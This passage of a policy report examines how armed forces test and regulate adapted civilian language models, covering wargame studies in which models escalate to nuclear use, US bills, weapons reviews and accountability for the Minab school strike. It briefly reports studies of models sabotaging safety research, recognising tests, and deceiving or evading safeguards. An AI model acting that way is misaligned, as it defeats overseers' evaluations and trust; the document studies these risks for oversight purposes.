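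Unlike outside testers, armed forces have the real requests that their staff send to models. They could record a month of staff work on a classified network, replay it to the adapted model and compare its answers with the original model's. The replayed requests would be hard to distinguish from live ones because they come from real work. OpenAI does something similar with internal traffic from its coding agent. The method is weaker for agents, because testers have to simulate everything the agent interacts with. It also covers only the kinds of work that staff have already given to a model.

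### Thirty days

Hegseth's target leaves a month between a model's public release and its deployment. Courtney reports that all three services he studied routinely take three to six months or longer just to authorise software for their networks. Each service also sets its own standard of evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy need not read the results before testing the same model for ships.

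Testers can learn something useful in a month. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, delivered its first findings four days later and finished on 13 November. It found a serious weakness, which OpenAI corrected, but it covered only one subject and had its tests ready. Checking 3,000 answers at ten minutes each would take officers 500 hours, which four people could do in a month. Checking three million would take 500,000 hours. Software can grade many answers much faster, but somebody still has to establish that the grading is right.

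The Pentagon could therefore find large losses within its deadline if it prepared the tests in advance, but it could not rule out rare ones. Courtney proposes matching the time to the risk, with 72 hours for office chatbots, 15 days for uses such as intelligence analysis, and the full process for targeting and other safety-critical uses. This is sensible if each approval covers a specific use and not just a model. Otherwise, a model that passed a three-day check for writing memos could later be used to rank buildings for air strikes.

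### Models in simulated crises

Most public experiments on how language models make military decisions are wargames that use civilian models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early example, and later experiments followed its design. Eight copies of one model each governed an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. The researchers tried five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times.

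Each action received a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and sometimes the score jumped by more than half in a single day. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, nuclear strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions.

GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training in safety and following instructions, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." This is the closest public evidence of how a model acts in a crisis without safety training, but it is a poor guide to how a military fine-tune would behave. GPT-4-Base had never learned to follow instructions properly, so some of its choices may have been closer to random than aggressive. A military model trained to refuse less would still keep much of its other training.

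*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) added a human comparison. The researchers had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise an American president during a clash with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and then had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose about as often as the experts did on 16 of 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. These counts overstate the similarity, because they include every action for which the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and 48 teams are too few to detect small differences.

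The models also responded strangely to their instructions. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though those priorities included avoiding escalation with China. This may be because protecting American lives ranked higher on the list. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

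*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Claude went at least as far as using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

Three of the model-led countries reached all-out nuclear war, one led by Gemini and two by GPT-5.2. Only Gemini chose it. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this happened in both GPT-5.2 cases after the model had already chosen very severe actions.

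Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the two causes. Still, a tester who had tried only open-ended crises would have badly misjudged the model.

The nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues is much larger and simpler. Researchers from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, five times each. On questions about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, but to use them in fewer than 2%. Threats and use together averaged 31% of answers when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy.

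The advice often changed when the researchers repeated a prompt, which is the most worrying result for a staff officer. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek, the model that PLA tenders name most often, was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25%. On 42% of the prompts, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that makes answers vary. A lower setting would probably have produced more agreement, but it would not have made the answers better. Gemini, the most consistent model, chose nuclear use most often.

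*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about a dispute over Greenland in which all eight models escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. In one run, Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the maximum escalation score while telling few detectable lies, so an army that checked only for honesty would have missed the escalation.

### What can a wargame show about real advice?

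GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in most of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of the nuclear benchmark's escalation answers. The figures measure different things, since a game lasts many turns and is counted if it includes one nuclear strike. The models in Payne's games were also trying to win, while in the benchmark they were advising on a single decision. Neither rate predicts how often GPT-5.2 would recommend a nuclear strike to a real headquarters.

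In real use, a person who receives the model's advice can also ask for reasons, compare it with other reports or ignore it, but in most of these experiments the model's choice simply took effect or was recorded. To learn whether a model makes officers more aggressive, researchers would have to give some officers the model's advice, withhold it from others and compare their decisions.

The results are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but named the countries after colours. A model from late 2026 would probably realise that it was in an exercise. It might then play more aggressively because nobody could get hurt, or more cautiously because it expected a safety researcher to grade it.

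Wargames are more useful for comparing models. An army can run the same crises many times, with the same wording, on a civilian model and on its own fine-tuned version to see whether fine-tuning made the advice more extreme or less consistent. It can also check whether fine-tuning made the model more sensitive to a deadline or a reworded briefing. No such comparison for a real military model appears to be public.

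### Who does the testing?

In the United States, section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Pentagon to create a standard framework for assessing its AI models. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the framework must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements. The level of assessment depends on the risk of the final use, which is the right principle for general-purpose models. Congress left the Pentagon to decide how well a model must perform.

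The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. If the Pentagon meets its own 30-day target, it will have replaced many of today's models by then. A "major" system has at least 500 users a year and is not used only for research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but a targeting tool with forty expert users would not, even though its mistakes could be far worse. Basumallik and colleagues say the act doesn't make clear how the Pentagon will assess smaller systems. NSPM-11 also ordered test methods, which were due sooner but are unpublished.

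The Pentagon's office for operational testing checks whether systems work in realistic conditions. The department's latest budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a draft law that would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous and AI systems perform as expected against "adaptive adversaries". It is unclear whether Congress has accepted the cut. With a third of its budget and more work, the office would probably have to rely more on tests by suppliers and by the military services that want the product.

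Government AI institutes have much of the relevant skill, but their published work concerns civilian models. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company, and whether they could recognise the tests. The team could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Such tests can reveal faults that an army will inherit from the original model, but they can't cover changes that an integrator makes later unless the institute also gets the adapted version. It is unknown whether the British institute or its American counterpart tests adapted versions in secret.

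Britain and France do not seem to have published test results for an adapted language model, even though Britain has a directive on defence AI, JSP 936. Some Chinese defence institutes have at least admitted that their samples were too small for statistical confidence.

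## What do the rules on autonomous weapons and military AI require?

Most rules on military AI apply to weapons or to decisions about using force, and their drafters mainly had missiles and drones in mind. A general-purpose model that ranks buildings as possible targets for an officer is not a weapon and doesn't make the final decision. Whether a rule applies to such a model often depends on its wording, such as whether it includes only systems that "engage" targets or also those that "recommend" them.

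### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, first published in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

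The semi-autonomous category is broad. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand, closely follows the directive's definitions. Under these definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize the selected ones and time the shot. If an officer picks the top building from a model's list and sends a missile, the weapon is at most semi-autonomous. If the model runs in planning software with no connection to the missile, it is probably not part of a weapon system.

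The directive's strictest control, a senior review, applies mainly to autonomous weapons. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it again before anyone uses it in operations. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and so are some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship.

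The directive's best-known requirement is that both kinds of weapon be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, explains that this requires "broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where, and why" the military uses the weapon, but doesn't require a person to control it by hand. For example, a commander might assess an area, decide to send in a weapon and then let it operate autonomously.

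The Pentagon has never clearly defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment, as the Arms Control Association points out. This leaves much unclear about how the standard applies to models that advise. An officer who approves eighty recommended targets in an hour has 45 seconds for each, which is enough to read a name and a grid reference but not to check the evidence. A human has still approved every strike, and the commander decides whether that counts as an appropriate level of judgment.

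According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive requires a weapon system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, to show that it has kept its safety features. An army should do something similar after fine-tuning any model. But the requirement applies to weapon systems, so it doesn't clearly cover a chatbot that an officer consults before choosing a target.

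#### Waivers and the missing update

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an "urgent military need". Congress has gradually added reporting requirements. Since 2024 the Pentagon has had to brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and since 2025 it has had to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified, but can have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last. Lawfare notes that the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis.

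Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon must give Congress the "anticipated" duration of a waiver, but section 1061 does not require a second notice if the waiver runs longer. An urgent exception could therefore last for years without attracting much attention.

NSPM-11 ordered the Secretary to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. The update is meant to keep up with AI's capabilities and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. If it has, the defence committees should have had their briefing, so members of Congress may know about changes that are not public.

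Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the Pentagon's existing definitions over replacing them, and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The most useful change would be to cover systems that recommend targets. An update could also loosen the rules by shortening the senior review, which would suit Hegseth's campaign against "blockers".

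### The defence bill for 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so it is the most likely way for rules on military AI to become law. The House has passed its version for fiscal year 2027 (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate committee approved its own by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Breaking Defense, 2026), but a vote to take it up in the full Senate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 needed (LegiScan, 2026, *US SB4784*). These votes were on a bill of more than a trillion dollars, so they are very weak evidence of senators' views on AI.

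The House committee released a final version of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 8 December (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. The final text may change or omit the AI provisions the committees drafted in June.

#### The Senate committee's framework

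The Senate committee wanted to write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify what the phrase requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. The bill would also legally require the existing senior review and set criteria for testing. Basumallik and colleagues observe that the bill does not directly address whether the department could still waive the review.

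Recording the "logic" of a target selection is straightforward for a program that follows written rules but difficult for a language model. The model can write an explanation of why it ranked a building first, but that explanation may not match the calculation that produced the ranking. A more dependable record would include the model's version, its standing instructions, the documents it received, its full answer and any changes the officer made. Investigators could then rerun the request to see whether the mistake recurs.

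The committee also proposed an incident repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful for models that advise, because an officer can catch a mistake before anyone is hurt. If an officer removes a hospital from the target list and reports the error, other headquarters can learn about it without having to discover it themselves. But officers can only report the mistakes they notice, and an officer with 45 seconds per target will miss some.

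The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, it leaves out Gillibrand's proposal to forbid AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. The ban is worth having, but hardly anybody proposes letting a language model make the launch decision. In the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, the models only recommended courses of action, and the Senate's ban would still allow a president to read such advice.

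The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also lists sections on using AI agents "at scale and speed", security standards for those agents, and a "functional bill of materials" for AI.

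The framework mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and also borrows from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework into the main text. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's provision as a way to keep human authority over lethal force. On domestic surveillance, one of the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the committee's text is less specific than other Democratic proposals.

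#### The House draft

The House draft is shorter, but it more clearly covers models that advise. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the wording, which expressly includes planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. It would cover a model that ranks buildings for air strikes, even if the model is not connected to a weapon.

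The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policy, four times as long as NSPM-11 allowed for updating the directive. The revised policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and stop each use of force. The draft leaves most other details to the department, so the guidelines could cover every targeting model but impose only minimal requirements.

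The House Armed Services Committee also included one section on AI incident reporting and another on a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models in its part of the bill. Incident reporting can work well with rapid deployment, because a headquarters that receives a new model every few months needs to hear quickly about the mistakes other headquarters have found. But fast deployment leaves less time for each model's faults to show up in reports before the next model arrives.

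#### Senator Gillibrand's bill

Gillibrand introduced her separate bill, S. 4656, on 2 June. It is better suited to adapted civilian models than either committee's draft because it regulates contracts and uses as well as weapons. It covers agreements for "development, training, fine-tuning, evaluation, hosting, integration, or provision" of AI for the Pentagon, so it applies to every supplier and integrator with a contract.

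Uses that would automatically count as high-consequence include AI that supports lethal targeting, expressly including target recommendation, and cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems. An official ranking at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman would have to approve each such application in writing before operational use. The Pentagon would first have to complete a legal review and realistic tests, including against an adversary where feasible. It would also have to document the application's known limitations and failure modes, set up logs, train operators to override it and plan for continued monitoring.

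The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before it first deployed a category of high-consequence application, but in extraordinary circumstances it could do so up to 48 hours afterwards. The notice would have to identify the accountable human decision-makers. One problem is that the duty applies to categories of application rather than individual models. If the Pentagon gave notice of "target recommendation" in 2027 and replaced the underlying model three times in 2028, the wording of this duty alone would not require a new notice for any of those replacements.

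The bill's list of incidents that suppliers must report is unusually relevant to alignment. It includes "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action, unless the supplier has already disclosed it to the Pentagon. It also includes poisoned fine-tuning data and unauthorised changes to system prompts or safety filters. A developer that found the model in its civilian product sometimes concealed failed steps from users would have to tell the Pentagon, which might be running a closely related model.

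This would help counter the perverse incentive that the Anthropic dispute created, because a supplier with private doubts would have a legal duty to share them. It would work less well for faults that appear only after military fine-tuning on a sealed network, where the developer can't see them. The duty would also apply only to suppliers of "frontier" models, which the Secretary designates. An army that downloads an open-weight model has no supplier to make a report.

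| | Senate committee | House | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reach a model that only advises? | Probably, where the model helps select targets | Yes, if the advice concerns the use of force | Yes, if the advice supports lethal targeting |
| Main demand | Supervision, manual control and records of target selection | New guidelines that identify the responsible people | Tests, legal review and written approval by a senior official |
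| Incidents | A repository of failures and near misses | A reporting section | Supplier reports, including of concerning model behaviour |

Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4697, broadens the definition of an autonomous weapon. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human involvement, while the directive's definition uses "select and engage". Because of the "or", a drone that recognises lorries by itself would count as autonomous even if a person chose which lorry to hit. The change would bring more systems under control, but also many existing weapons that cause little worry.

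Campaigners want Congress to go beyond the existing directive. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for a law under which only a person can decide to take a life, and must do so without "rubber-stamping a machine's recommendations". The group argued that contractors, technology companies and officials would otherwise make the rules. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also called for strong limits in the 2027 act. Basumallik and colleagues worry that detailed rules will go out of date, and suggest that such rules expire after a year or two so that Congress has to review them.

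#### Two laws already in force

Two further provisions of the 2026 act apply to AI whether or not it is in a weapon. Section 1513 requires a security framework against insider threats, poisoned data and tampering by adversaries, which the Pentagon must then apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Officials writing the framework must weigh the harm from delay against the risks to national security. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had already said which he considered greater.

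Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to prepare policy on advanced AI, including safeguards for "appropriate human decision-making". Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own, and by the end of June there was no public sign that it had met. Even if the committee has met on time, it may hold only three or four quarterly meetings before the report is due.

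### Does a new model need a new weapons review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, France, Germany and China are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons.

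The article suits weapons whose effects stay the same. Lawyers can review a new artillery shell once, because every shell of that type will behave much the same way. To review an AI model, they would have to know what it would recommend in situations nobody has tried, and its supplier may replace it within months.

The first difficulty is whether a model that advises counts as a means or method of warfare. On a narrow reading it doesn't, because the missile causes the damage and lawyers have already reviewed it. Klaudia Klonowska argues for a wider reading in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022). That reading makes more sense for targeting. If a headquarters takes most of its targets from a model, the model has become part of how that army fights, and reviewing only the missile would miss the part most likely to cause an unlawful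 strike. The same reasoning would not extend to a model that does administrative work, such as scheduling medical appointments.

Article 36 does not mention updates, but the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and weapons modified after they have passed a review. An army that replaces the language model in its targeting software could argue that the function is the same, because the software still ranks targets. But the new model may make completely different errors, such as mistaking ambulances for troop carriers when the old one missed camouflaged vehicles.

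Repeating the full legal review for every update would be impractical, and most updates won't change anything legally important. A workable rule would have lawyers approve a system based on a fixed set of tests, including cases with hospitals, surrendering soldiers and doubtful identifications. Engineers would repeat the tests after each new version, round of fine-tuning or major change in instructions, and the lawyers would review the system again if its performance fell below an agreed level. The tests would still miss rare errors.

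Only a minority of states are known to hold regular weapons reviews, and they seldom publish the results, so nobody outside the armed forces can tell whether a civilian language model adapted for military use has ever gone through one.

### Declarations that cover almost everything

Some international declarations clearly cover models that give advice, but none is legally binding. The broadest is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and even payroll and recruitment software. Governments that endorse it commit to legal reviews, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

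More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, including Britain, France and Germany, but not China or Russia. The declaration sets no limits on error rates and no deadlines, and it doesn't require inspections, so a government that barely tests its models can still claim to comply. An early version would also have committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 omitted that commitment.

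The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, and support for the summit texts has shrunk as they have become more specific. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China supported a general call to action. China then declined to endorse the more detailed blueprint from Seoul in 2024. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed principles on human responsibility, testing and chains of command, and that the United States and China did not sign.

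In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. Russia and India voted against, China abstained and the United States voted in favour. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a successor resolution in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, put forward by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 159 votes to 2. It affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, which would include the fine-tuning of a civilian model. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and this one leaves them to work out what the law requires of someone choosing training data.

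### The Geneva decision

The talks most likely to produce rules take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, its members agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

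The members left open whether the rules will be legally binding, which is the main point of disagreement. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. More than 120 countries and the Red Cross have called for a treaty. France and Germany have favoured banning weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating the rest. Because the convention works by consensus, a single government can block or weaken the result. Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but the countries with the most advanced military AI might not join.

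China has supported a ban in principle but has defined the weapons it would cover very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve in ways people do not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to it would require China to give up almost nothing.

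The Geneva text is also unlikely to cover general-purpose models that only give advice. The experts' 2025 working draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. If that wording is kept, a language model could propose every target in a campaign and still fall outside the rules, as long as an officer approved each strike.

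## Who is accountable when an adapted model causes harm?

Even where no special rule covers a model that only recommends targets, the ordinary laws of war, military discipline and civil liability still apply to the people who build and use it. Suppose an integrator takes a civilian model, fine-tunes it on military reports so that it refuses fewer requests, and builds it into planning software. A headquarters uses the software to rank forty buildings as targets. The top-ranked building was a barracks until 2021 and is now a hospital. One line in the data records the change, but the ranking doesn't reflect it. An officer who has 45 seconds to review each target approves the strike, and thirty people die.

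Investigators later rerun the request 20 times on each version of the model. The original civilian model detects the line in 19 runs and the fine-tuned model in 6.

| Party | What it knew | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the original model behaves, but nothing about this use | The original training, the terms of sale and any warnings |
| Integrator | How it changed the model, and whether anyone compared the two versions | The fine-tuning, the data that reach the model and the way the ranking appears |
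| Test office | What its tests showed, or nothing if somebody waived them | Approval of the system, if it had the power to refuse |
| Officer | A name, a grid reference and a rank | The decision to strike this building |
| Commander | How fast the staff worked and how much they relied on the software | The time for each target, the number of staff and the choice to use the model |
| State | In principle, everything its officials knew | Purchasing, testing rules and the military operation |

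The officer had the most direct control over the strike but nearly the least information about the model.

### The school in Minab

The closest documented case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on the country. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), though other counts are somewhat higher.

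The United States was almost certainly responsible. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that video and missile fragments point to Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. The building was once part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The US military opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026). The administration has not directly accepted responsibility, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

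American forces' use of AI to choose targets in Iran is also well established. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said they relied on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The role of Anthropic's Claude is less clear. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest.

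Accounts of AI's role in the Minab strike come from anonymous sources. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, not AI. Officers had reportedly used an old Defense Intelligence Agency record that still labelled the school as part of the base. In October, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target and that some staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this partly to staff cuts.

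Both accounts could be true. Maven may have passed on an old error, and staff may have trusted the error more because it came from Maven. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that "human error" is hard to separate from a system that shapes how people process intelligence. But no public evidence shows that a language model put the school on the list, let alone that fine-tuning caused the mistake. The bad strike at Minab, though part of an AI-assisted campaign, is therefore not a documented failure of an adapted civilian model.

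According to press reports cited in a letter from Senator Schiff's office (2026) to the Pentagon, an analyst flagged the change at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The letter also cites an allegation that staff ignored warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency". The letter repeats press reports and does not independently confirm them.

Lawmakers say in a CNN article carried by Egypt Independent that the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command has held it since. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and it is unclear whether it has since. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The White House rejected the mission's report. "Reasonable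 grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission did not have the Pentagon's internal records.

Evidence from other campaigns is thin. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm in Somalia rose when the United States introduced early AI targeting there, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the timing alone does not show that AI was the cause. Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. More accurate object identification might not have saved the school, because a system can recognise a building correctly and still attach an old label to it.

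### When is a mistaken strike a crime?

Under the laws of war, armed forces may attack only military objectives. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and in case of doubt must presume that a building such as a school or hospital is civilian. According to Just Security, the United States treats a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military as sufficient. In the imagined case, the dispute would be over whether it was reasonable to spend 45 seconds on the decision and rely on an unchecked ranking.

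A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to attack civilian objects "intentionally". Just Security concludes that even gross negligence does not meet this standard. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) argues that recklessness can be enough, citing a 2003 judgment in which the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. Kumar accepts that lawyers disagree and that the US military generally reads "wilfully" as deliberately.

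The officer in the imagined case thought the hospital was a barracks, so a court that required intent would acquit. If recklessness is enough, the outcome depends on whether the officer knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Approving the strike in 45 seconds looks reckless if the officer knew from a test report that the model misses changes in a building's use. If nobody tested the model, the officer had no such warning and is much safer from prosecution. This gives armed forces an incentive to avoid testing, because a test that finds a fault also creates evidence against anyone who ignores it.

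Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, offers a partial remedy in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She argues that a gross failure to verify a target can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness. She also thinks configuring a targeting platform badly, for instance by not making it flag old data, can violate the duty to take precautions.

American military law has a lower threshold. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction for negligently failing in a known duty. Just Security considers this the most realistic charge over Minab, since prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But they would have to tie the failure to a particular person, and an officer who followed the headquarters' procedure may not have neglected any duty, even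 if the procedure was bad.

#### The commander and the testers

Command responsibility makes a military commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew or should have known about. Just Security describes the test as knowledge or conscious disregard, but the Rome Statute uses conscious disregard for civilian superiors. Even the lower standard for military commanders would not help much here, because if the officer committed no crime, the commander has no subordinate's crime to answer for.

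The commander's decisions are a more promising basis for accountability. A commander who allows 45 seconds per target, or starts a campaign without having the old records checked, limits what the officer can feasibly verify. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command, because senior officers can order precautions that junior ones cannot. She also cites a ProPublica finding that the Pentagon had dismantled 90% of its civilian-harm teams under Hegseth.

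A tester who skips a compulsory test may be derelict too. But if a senior board has lawfully waived the test, the tester no longer has a duty to run it, and the board members made that decision months before anyone had heard of the hospital.

The record of past prosecutions is poor. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military found that staff had broken the rules but decided it was not a war crime because the attack was unintentional. It disciplined some of them, mostly lightly. Kumar finds the same pattern in cases going back to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

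### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when soldiers exceed their orders. The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies it to armed conflict. The state remains responsible when a model contributes to a decision to strike, because the strike is still an act of its armed forces. If the strike was unlawful, the state owes full reparation, including compensation, even if no court convicts anyone.

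Compensation is difficult to collect. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it ruled in 2012 that states keep their immunity in foreign courts over the conduct of their armed forces in war. Both Americans and foreigners can sue the US government for negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Act excludes claims arising from wartime combat or from injuries suffered abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the exclusion for injuries abroad applies even if the negligent decision was made in the United States, so the families could not avoid it by arguing that a test in Virginia was badly run.

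Victims sometimes receive an ex gratia payment, which a government makes without admitting wrongdoing. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the UN mission urged the United States to pay the Iranian victims full compensation. The United States does not recognise the mission's findings.

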